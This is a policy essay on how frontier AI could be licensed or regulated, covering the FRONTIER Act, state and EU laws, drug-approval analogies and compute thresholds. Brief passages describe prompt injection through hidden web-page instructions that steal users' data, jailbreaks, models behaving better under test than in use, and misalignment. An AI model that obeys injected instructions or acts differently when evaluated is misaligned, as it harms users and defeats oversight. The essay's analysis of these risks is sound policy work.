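In a November 2025 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Eric Bressman and three co-authors proposed licensing the AI itself for use in medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software as a device, an approach that works best for a product with one narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions. A generative AI product can do many tasks, and it may combine one company's model with changes and additions by several others. Bressman and his colleagues think the rules for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under supervision, would suit such products better.

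An AI system would first have to pass the equivalent of a medical board exam, and then a supervised trial in selected hospitals, called a "residency" in the proposal. The licence would specify what the system could do, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital would decide which of the permitted tasks to allow, and could switch the system off if it performed badly. The system would take updated tests every year, and a board could demand changes, put it on probation or withdraw its licence. For riskier tasks, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for harm. The developer would become liable as the system worked more independently, for instance on low-risk tasks.

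This is approval of a product with limits on how hospitals may use it, even though it borrows the terms "exam" and "residency". The threat of losing a licence deters doctors because it would end their careers, but here it could deter only the developer. The comparison with human clinicians can also mislead. Choi cites evidence that AI systems often perform much worse in real use than in tests, so regulators would probably learn more from the supervised trial than from the exam. A fault in a popular system could also harm patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, which one bad doctor could not do. Supervisors may miss errors too, since Sharma cites research showing that people often overestimate how accurate an AI system is.

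The proposal would be harder to apply to frontier models in general. A hospital can define the task of reading an X-ray and compare the system's answers with what later happened to the patients. Nobody could list every task people might give a general-purpose model. A trial would also be a poor way to learn about catastrophic harm, because regulators could not allow such harm even once.

### What lawmakers have done instead

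Sharma's plan appears to have found no sponsor in Congress or any state legislature in 2025 or 2026. Lawmakers have been more interested in stopping AI from doing the work of existing professions. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in April that Maine had banned offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. New Hampshire's legislature has considered a bill on the use of AI in services that require a licence, according to LegiPlex's *New Hampshire Senate Bill SB640* (2026). In Congress, the CHATBOT Act, listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), would stop companies from offering chatbots that imply they hold a professional licence.

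The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would penalise individuals for breaking a ban, which is different from licensing people to do the work. The state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The Illinois law may nevertheless create a new occupation, because it requires audits of AI developers. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, points out that the profession the law describes does not yet exist. States could license AI auditors individually, as they license accountants. Unlike Sharma's engineers, an outside auditor would not depend on the company for promotion, but might still depend on it for fees.

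## What would a permit for an AI company require?

A permit held by an AI company could set conditions on who guards its research secrets, how it vets new staff and whether its safety committee keeps meeting. A regulator could withdraw the permit if the company broke those conditions. An engineer who has to approve a model can refuse to sign, but may have no say over these matters. No American law yet creates such a permit for frontier AI, although a bill now before Congress contains many of the parts.

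### Dangers that a model test would miss

The fullest case for regulating the company is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House's science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor. They argue that some of the worst risks come from how a developer runs its business, so even a perfect test of each model would miss them.

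Theft is their simplest example. If a developer discovers a much better way to train models and guards it badly, a foreign state could steal the method and build a powerful model, even if all the developer's own models are harmless. A company could also hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent such things.

Other risks depend on how a company uses its models. If a developer uses a model to make money on the financial markets, the danger depends partly on which other systems and staff the model works with. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a developer might remove any secret data about biological weapons from a very capable agent that can carry out long tasks alone, but leave that data in a much weaker model. A regulator who tested each model separately could pass both. Hundreds of small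 models working as a team might also do things that none of them could do alone.

These examples are hypothetical, and a regulator could deal with some of them by testing models in combination. But the tester would need information about the company, namely which combinations it uses. Testing a model also wouldn't reveal whether the company had hired a spy.

### Is an AI developer like a bank?

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as whole institutions, and contrast them with drug makers, which need approval for each product. A bank's products can quickly become unsafe if the bank starts to manage its money badly, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

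They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank account. Users keep finding new ways to talk a model out of its safeguards, and criminals hide instructions on web pages to trick AI agents into handing over their users' private information. A safe model may become unsafe within days unless the company keeps watching for attacks and responding to them. If the company uses a flawed model to train new models or to watch for intruders, the flaw may also spread to all its other work.

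The comparison fits models that a company runs on its own computers, but it fits open-weight models less well because the developer can't monitor or repair downloaded copies. For open-weight models, the decision to publish matters most, as it does with a drug.

Bank supervisors can also calculate how much of its own money a bank has to absorb losses, and require a minimum. Even so, many supervised banks needed rescuing in 2008. Nobody has an equivalent number for the safety of an AI company, so its supervisors would have to rely much more on judgement.

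### A billion dollars a year

A law that regulates AI companies still has to define which ones it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They say lawmakers could choose a different amount, or count only spending on computing.

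Spending is easier for legislators to follow than the technical details of training, and the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. A high spending threshold exempts start-ups and lets a small regulator concentrate on the five to ten American firms at the frontier. It also gives companies no reason to avoid learning about their own models. If a law applied only to models with certain dangerous abilities, a developer could stay outside it by not looking for those abilities.

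A spending trigger also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that developers update their models almost weekly. A law that required a report on every new model would have to specify which updates count as new models. Under a company-level law, the developer could instead report at fixed intervals on any major new abilities it had found, and before any decision that seriously increased the risk.

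Companies might try to split their spending between subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Banking and labour law already let officials treat commonly controlled firms as one, and the split would be hard to hide because there are so few companies at the frontier. A more serious problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, but argue that the leading companies would still need special rules because the newest dangers are likely to appear at those companies first.

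Neither author endorses a licence. They defend the trigger for regulation but leave open what the rules should require, partly because they may disagree with each other. The mildest rules they consider would only require companies to disclose their riskiest activities. Stricter rules could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the most dangerous decisions. The strictest would resemble the regime for nuclear power plants, with an operating licence for each site, constant inspection and security clearances for staff.

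### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, falls between those extremes. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, first published a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which also covered topics such as workforce training and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states opposed the draft because it would have overridden many state laws. The sponsors then cut it down to the rules for frontier developers and narrowed the override.

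The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives sorts companies into three tiers, and each company would also have to meet the duties of the tiers below its own. The dollar thresholds apply to totals over the previous 36 months, including those of a company's affiliates.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model offered to outsiders; report critical safety incidents |
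| Large frontier developer | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed body to judge whether the company's safety practices are adequate |

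All three tiers address catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or it might carry out a cyberattack without human supervision. A company has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model.

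A safety framework is a company's written plan for managing these risks. It must set out how much risk the company will accept, how it tests for dangerous abilities, how it protects unreleased weights and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these plans. The bill requires frameworks to cover the security of weights but doesn't mention training methods, so frameworks might not cover the stolen secret Ball and Ramakrishnan describe unless the department required them to.

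The second and third tiers involve different checks. Suppose a company's framework promises two days of testing to see whether a new model could help a terrorist make a virus more infectious. The annual auditor checks that the company did the testing. The licensed body, called an independent verification organisation (IVO), must also judge whether two days are enough.

One clause of the bill requires registration, though it resembles a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which must name the company's owners and contacts. But the company has no test to pass, and the bill gives officials no power to reject a complete and truthful statement or to cancel it for bad conduct. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, while a company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years spends about $9 million a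 day.

For most other breaches, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation for each day it continues. That would hurt a company in the second tier, but some of the largest might accept it as a business expense.

The scheme also depends on an office that doesn't exist yet, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this office in a single line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for safety frameworks and IVOs, and to define which changes to a model are big enough to require a new report.

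Another LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, criticises the sponsors for dropping the earlier draft's protection for whistleblowers. Employees could still report an incident to the government in confidence, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them if it found out. After the whistleblower cases at Boeing, this seems a serious omission, because the regulator would rely on employees to reveal what the company's official reports leave out.

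### Three invented companies

The bill and the $1 billion trigger sometimes apply to different companies. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and none belongs to a larger group. Alder sells a popular chatbot. Birch is a research company with rich investors and nothing to sell yet. Cedar sells AI tools to law firms and plans to spend $800 million on AI this year.

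| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, past three years | $30 billion | $0 | $400 million |
| AI spending, past three years | $40 billion | $12 billion | $1.8 billion |
| AI spending, last calendar year | $18 billion | $6 billion | $700 million |
| Tier under the FRONTIER Act | Very large | Lowest | Large |
| Must it publish a framework and hire an auditor? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must it hire an IVO? | Yes | No | No |
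| Does the $1 billion trigger cover it? | Yes | Yes | No |

Birch has spent more than six times as much as Cedar but has fewer duties under the bill, because both upper tiers require revenue as well as spending. If Birch used its model only for its own research, it would not have to publish a report on it, since that duty begins when a company offers a model to outsiders. Birch would still have to tell the government about critical safety incidents, and the Commerce Department could restrict the model in an emergency. But no outsider would regularly check whether Birch was taking sensible precautions.

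Daniel King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but calls this a loophole. He wants the top tier to include any frontier developer that passes either the revenue or the spending threshold. That would cover Birch, but it could also cover a supermarket chain that trained one frontier model for its own use, since most large chains take in more than $5 billion over three years. A test based on spending alone would be simpler, and a company that can spend $10 billion on AI can afford an assessor even if it has no customers.

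Under the $1 billion trigger, by contrast, Birch counts as a frontier developer and Cedar does not. Birch would be covered even if it had never trained a model above the compute threshold, perhaps because it had spent its money on large teams of small models. Cedar's exemption is easy to defend if its models are well behind the leaders', but harder to defend if it has found a cheap way to match them.

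### Private assessors with a government licence

The FRONTIER Act does contain a true licence, but for the IVO rather than the AI developer. King traces the idea to an April 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their scheme, the government sets a goal for regulation, such as keeping risk below a set level, and licenses private regulators that compete to find the best way to meet it. Each AI company has to hire one of these regulators.

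The main attraction of private regulators is expertise, since they can pay experts more than the government can. They can also change their methods without waiting for a new law. If one regulator's tests are slow and clumsy, AI companies can hire another with better tests. But companies could also choose the most lenient regulator, so the scheme depends on the government being willing to revoke the licences of lax ones.

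In a version that Ball proposed in 2025, joining would be voluntary, so this would be certification rather than a licence. A developer that met a private body's standards would receive a certificate and protection from some lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models. That protection would be valuable to a company with millions of customers it can't monitor, but the most reckless developers might prefer to stay out and risk being sued.

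The FRONTIER Act makes the assessment compulsory for the largest companies. An applicant for an IVO licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for judging developers. Once hired, the IVO can see the company's records and systems and question its staff. At least every six months, the IVO must send a report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company can't delay bad news or ask for changes first. The company then has 14 days to say what it will do about any problems, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether that is enough.

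The IVO has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an unusual safety standard, because a very useful model could pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one. The IVO must also estimate the benefits of a general-purpose technology, which even economists would struggle to do.

The company must publish the IVO's report, though it may black out trade secrets and sensitive details. If the IVO finds the company's precautions inadequate, no clause in the bill directly orders the company to carry out the IVO's recommendations, but the Under Secretary's rules might add such a duty. The bill would fine a company for hiding records or misleading the government. Without such a rule, a company could respond to the report, accept the bad publicity and continue as before, unless the danger was serious and imminent enough to justify an emergency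 order.

The government must revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO loses its independence, departs seriously from its plan or keeps using obsolete methods. It must also do so if models that the IVO verified turn out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the developer ignored it. This gives an IVO a reason to put its doubts in writing, but catastrophes are rare, which weakens that incentive, since a lax IVO could keep its licence for many years before anyone found out. The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

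Revoking an IVO's licence may be difficult too, because few organisations have the skill to assess a frontier developer. If only two or three earned licences, closing one could leave the others unable to take on its clients. The auditing industry has had that problem since Arthur Andersen's collapse. The bill asks Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, to report every year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they are.

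### Stopping a model in an emergency

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", whichever tier its developer is in. An IVO that discovers such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. If there was no time for that, the Secretary could issue the order first. The company would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with written reasons. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only after a fresh look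 at the facts.

An order would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the company could not evade it by slightly changing the model and renaming it. The maximum fine would be $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

These orders could stop a dangerous project quickly. They are much less suited to a company that is careless in general, because the Secretary would have to identify a particular model and show that a catastrophe was possible soon. A developer that vetted its staff badly and ignored its IVO for two years might not give the Secretary grounds for an order until something went wrong.

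### Where the bill stands

The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives referred it to two committees the day they introduced it. According to King, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the earlier draft "net-negative as written" but described the new version as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee to start amending the bill in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that Congress was far from consensus and that President Trump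 still opposed regulation. The bill was apparently still in committee in early December.

The bill's main checks, the compulsory assessments, would begin at least 18 months after it became law if the Under Secretary's office used all its time. The office would have about six months to write the rules for IVOs and would then have to license the first IVO. Very large developers would have another year to hire one.

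### What California, New York, Illinois and the EU already require

Three states have passed their own laws without waiting for Congress. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) compared these laws in October 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, they impose duties on companies but don't require a licence that could be revoked.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Developers of any size must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers, which the federal bill does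 not. It does not require outside audits. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires developers to hire outside auditors.

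Birch would also avoid the main duties in California and New York, because it has no revenue. So would Cedar, which earns less than $500 million a year. Both states use revenue to exempt small companies, but this also exempts a company that has spent $12 billion.

The FRONTIER Act would largely replace these duties with federal ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office names all three state laws as the Act's targets. States could no longer impose their own rules on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children from it and decide what their own agencies buy. Developers would have one set of paperwork instead of several, but the public would be worse off if the federal office turned out to be weak, because the states could not easily make up for it.

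The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it. Most of these duties apply once the provider offers the model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Every provider must document how it built the model and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. The strictest rules apply to models that could pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

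The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million, far more than under the state laws. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But a provider doesn't need the Commission's permission before it starts training or selling a model. The power to withdraw also applies to one model at a time, so the company could keep offering its others.

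### What a true permit would add

Under all these laws, a company may build frontier models unless an official finds a reason to intervene. If a permit were required, the company would have to satisfy the regulator before it began, and the regulator could refuse if the evidence was unclear. Birch would need to apply as soon as its plans passed the trigger, instead of training its first large model and waiting to see which tier it fell into.

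The conditions could cover risks that tests of individual models miss. A company might have to show that it separates its most valuable research secrets from the rest of its network, runs background checks on people with access to them, and records how its staff use unreleased models. It might also need a safety officer who reports directly to the board, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's middle range. It would need the regulator's consent to weaken any of these arrangements, whereas Anthropic could revise its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026 without outside approval.

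A permit would also give an IVO's findings more force. If the IVO said that two days of testing wasn't enough, the regulator could make a longer test a condition of keeping the permit. The company could appeal, but it couldn't just ignore the advice.

Requiring a regulator's approval before a company starts can delay a good company, and officials who know less than the applicant may ask for the wrong precautions. Inspections of finished work seem to have changed how audit firms behave, but there is less reason to think a long application would do the same. A permit granted once and followed by little inspection might be worse than the FRONTIER Act's regular assessments, because it would look like a guarantee.

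### Would a regulator ever close a leading company?

Finally, a permit lets the regulator threaten to revoke it. For Cedar, that threat is believable. Its customers would be annoyed, but they could buy similar tools elsewhere within weeks. The threat is much less believable for Alder, because hospitals, software firms and government agencies might depend on its models constantly. If the regulator shut those models off, the public might blame the regulator for the damage.

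Officials would have other reasons to hesitate before closing a company. If it was one of the few at the frontier, closing it could strengthen its rivals. Politicians might also fear that the closure would help China. Closing the company would not remove the danger, because the model weights would still be on its computers and the people who guarded them would be looking for new jobs.

A company can guess all this, and a penalty that it doesn't expect to suffer won't deter it much. A smaller penalty can deter it more if it thinks the regulator is likelier to use it. Suppose Alder could save $2 billion by skipping a safeguard. Losing its permit would cost it $100 billion, but it thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the regulator would go that far. The expected loss is $1 billion, so Alder would still gain by breaking the rule. Now suppose the regulator could instead stop Alder from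 training new models for a year, which would cost it $10 billion, and Alder thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it would. The expected loss is then $5 billion, which is more than Alder would save by skipping the safeguard.

Bank regulators have used a penalty of this kind. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, one of America's largest banks, from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, because employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The bank stayed open and customers kept their accounts, but it could not expand as its competitors did. The Federal Reserve lifted the limit in 2025, after the bank had overhauled its management and controls.

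For an AI company, the nearest equivalent would be to separate permission to develop new models from permission to keep running existing ones. A regulator could then suspend development with little effect on customers. In a fast-moving industry, a company that could not train anything new for a year would fall behind, and its investors and best researchers would know it. The suspension would have to cover internal projects too, or the company could spend the year building its next model in private. If an existing model were the danger, suspending development would be the wrong remedy, and the regulator would still need something like the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders.

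Regulators can also make closure less disruptive. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, officials took it over on a Friday and customers could reach their money on Monday. They could do this because a government agency had the legal power, staff and experience to run a failed bank. No agency could currently take over an AI developer in a weekend. A law could require each permit holder to have a closure plan that sets out who would guard the model weights and who would keep essential services running. Another developer might have to run the models temporarily, which would require finding enough spare chips and giving a competitor the company's most valuable secrets.

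## What would approving each AI model involve?

A regulator that approved models one at a time could refuse a dangerous one without closing the company that made it. But officials would have to judge every new frontier model and decide when to do so.

### Before training, before internal use or before release

A government could require permission before a developer trains a model, before the developer's own staff use it, or before outsiders can. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discussed licences for releasing frontier models and possibly for developing them. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them necessarily agreed with every claim. The paper pointed out that a developer may not know what a new model can do, can't reliably stop people from misusing it after release, and may lose control of it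 if someone steals or copies it. Tests before release help with unknown abilities and misuse, but officials would need to check security before training starts.

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a full approval process, based mainly on how the FAA approves aircraft designs. A developer planning a very large training run would first apply for a training authorisation. In the application, the developer would describe the model, forecast how its abilities will grow during training and show that security measures are in place. While the model trains under supervision, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one.

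For example, the regulator might require that the model give a beginner no real help in making a biological weapon. To test this, the developer could compare how far volunteers get on a harmless substitute task with and without the model. If the model met every requirement, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating how the developer may release the model and which precautions must continue.

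Before training, officials have no model to test, so they can judge only the developer's plans and security. The developer's forecast of the model's abilities may be badly wrong. *Certified Safe* therefore suggests estimating those abilities at several points during training, to learn how predictable they are. A regulator could stop the run if the model was much more capable than forecast.

Internal use is the easiest stage to overlook. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a new model could affect the company's security and its next models before any customer has tried it. A regulator would also struggle to notice unauthorised use by a company's staff, which is one reason *Certified Safe* recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers. The law would have to distinguish using a model from testing it, since nobody can test a model without running it. It could allow tests on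 an isolated system but require permission before the model works on the company's real software or helps to train its successor.

By the time a model is released, the regulator can have months of test results. If the company keeps the weights private, the regulator can approve the model for a few thousand users first and extend the approval later. If the company wants to publish the weights, the regulator can decide only once, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

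### What drug approval has achieved, and what it has cost

American drug approval began after a medicine killed more than 100 people. In 1937 S.E. Massengill sold a liquid medicine for strep throat that contained a chemical used in antifreeze. The company had checked its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. As *Certified Safe* recounts, Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In 1962 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required companies to show in trials that a drug worked.

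A company tests a new drug on animals and then needs permission to try it on people. In Phase I trials, the company usually gives the drug to a small number of healthy volunteers to find out whether it is toxic. Phase II and III trials test its safety and benefits in larger groups of patients. The company submits the results to the FDA and can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. Afterwards the FDA can demand more trials, change the warnings or take the drug off the market.

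In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that this system is powerful because it combines compulsory tests with a veto. Companies test more thoroughly than they otherwise would, because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers. They also have a reason to behave well after one drug succeeds, since their future profits depend on getting others approved. That incentive could be even stronger for AI developers, which release new models much more often.

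The best-known success of the American system was blocking thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children around the world. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the American applicant for better evidence and never approved the drug. *Certified Safe* puts the number of American cases at 17.

But approval can keep good drugs from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), found that companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the 1962 law and about 16 a year after it. He saw little sign that the law had mainly kept out drugs that didn't work. Companies also introduced fewer new drugs in Britain during those years, so the American law probably explains only part of the fall.

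Later evidence suggests that more staff can reduce the delay. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for review deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues, in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), estimated that the faster approvals saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that any additional unsafe drugs caused the loss of at most 56,000. But that same year, Carpenter and two other researchers reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. The FDA disputed some of their data. If their finding is right, a deadline can lead officials to approve a drug before they have finished examining it.

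Waiting for approval would use up a larger share of an AI model's commercial life than of a drug's. A drug can earn money for a decade or more, so a six-month review takes up a small part of that time. If a developer replaces its models every year, the same review would take up half of each model's commercial life.

### Why AI is a poor fit

Carpenter and Ezell examine the conditions that make drug approval workable, and conclude that frontier AI lacks several of them. They take no position on whether drug approval does more good than harm.

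A drug regulator judges a molecule that is the same in every patient, so researchers can combine results from thousands of people. Developers and their customers, however, keep changing AI models by training them further or connecting them to software that lets them act on their own, so tests of one version may not apply to the next. The company that deploys a model often did not build it, and may change the safeguards without the knowledge or access needed to test the result.

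Drug regulators also know most of the harms to look for. They have decades of experience with liver damage, for instance, and can estimate how often a drug will cause it. Nobody can list all the ways a frontier model might cause a catastrophe, let alone estimate the probability of each. AI companies rely heavily on red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, but the experts look for failures they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial institutions faced before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

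Even a known type of failure is hard to find if it is rare. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one conversation out of ten million. Testers who run a million conversations have about a 10 percent chance of seeing the failure. If the public has 100 million conversations a day with the model, the failure will happen about ten times a day. A drug with such a rare side effect might well deserve approval because each case would harm one patient, but one failure of an AI model could harm many people at once.

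Drug development is also difficult to hide. Trials need hospitals, doctors and patients, and insurers rarely pay for unapproved drugs. An AI developer, by contrast, can train and use a model with only its own staff. Very large training runs need enough chips and electricity that data-centre operators could report them, but small or foreign projects would be harder to detect. American bank regulators employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022, and there is no comparable workforce for AI.

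A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, so it is unlikely to harm anyone. But someone could still steal and use an AI model that its developer had decided not to release. An AI regulator therefore can't rely on the power to block sales as much as the FDA does.

Drug regulators have trouble enforcing the conditions they attach to approvals. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, the companies had completed only 26. An AI regulator that approved models early, on the promise of more tests later, could have the same problem.

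Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI, but they suggest learning from milder rules first, such as registration and incident reporting, while researchers develop better tests. American drug regulation grew in a similar way. A 1906 law let the government remove bad medicines only after they were on sale, and Congress added the power to block them before sale in 1938. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, with this approach, the first serious AI accident could be too severe to learn from. A regulator could reduce that danger by using the milder rules for most models and requiring approval for the few most capable ones.

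### The 10^26 trigger

A law that keeps approval for the most capable models needs a trigger that tells developers when to apply. The FRONTIER Act and the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* both use 10^26 training operations. Developers can estimate this total in advance with a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. The table applies the rule to invented examples.

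| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large model | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^26 | 102% |
| The same model with less data | 1 trillion | 16 trillion | 9.6 × 10^25 | 96% |
| A small model with a lot of data | 30 billion | 30 trillion | 5.4 × 10^24 | 5.4% |
| Extra training for the large model | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 6 × 10^21 | 0.006% |

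Using the amount of computing as the trigger is practical because a developer must know roughly how much it will need before booking the chips, and the data centre can check the figure. But the amount of computing doesn't directly measure how dangerous a model is, and some dangerous models need much less of it than others. Anderljung and colleagues proposed it only as a first way to identify models that might be dangerous.

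The small model in the table would fall well below the threshold, even if it was very capable. Developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones. This technique, called distillation, can pass on much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The Senate bill does not specify whether the larger model's training counts towards the smaller one's total. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the calculation. If the large model in the table used 50 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, its total would fall to 5.1 × 10^24.

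Training totals also leave out some of the computing that improves the results of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. After the initial training, the developer uses reinforcement learning, which means giving the model many problems and rewarding successful attempts. A law can count that work as training, although the six-times rule leaves much of it out. But a reasoning model also gets better results by doing more work on each question after training ends. Writing 100,000 tokens of working instead of a 500-token reply takes about 200 times as much computing, but does not change the model's training total.

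Other changes after training are just as hard to cover. The extra training in the last row of the table could teach a model a dangerous skill or weaken its safeguards, but it adds almost nothing to the total. Software that lets the model run programs or work with other models adds nothing. California's law counts later training by the developer, but this helps cover such changes only when that training is large.

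A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using an eighth of the computing two years later. The Senate bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

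### Should the trigger measure ability instead?

A trigger could instead depend on how well a model performs. One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A lower score is better. Suppose a model predicts a three-word sentence one word at a time, and gives the words that appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words.

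A trigger based on perplexity would close some of the gaps left by one based on training compute. A small model that predicted text as well as a large one would get the same score, however little compute was used to train it. Developers can also forecast perplexity fairly well from smaller training runs, so a regulator could ask for an estimate before the full run.

But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, for example, can make a model much better at finishing a long programming task without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity could push companies to do more of that kind of training. A company could also game the measure, for instance by submitting a version of its model that gave slightly worse probabilities but was just as useful.

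Perplexity therefore has much the same weakness as training compute, because a company can stay below the limit while its models become more dangerous. A regulator would do better to use several triggers. It could use training compute to decide who has to register before training, and test the finished models to decide which ones need a full review.

### What can present tests prove?

A full review would need convincing evidence that a model is safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows what a developer can currently offer. It is 186 pages long, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One part covers misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. Its argument rests on eight main claims, including that its models are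 unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

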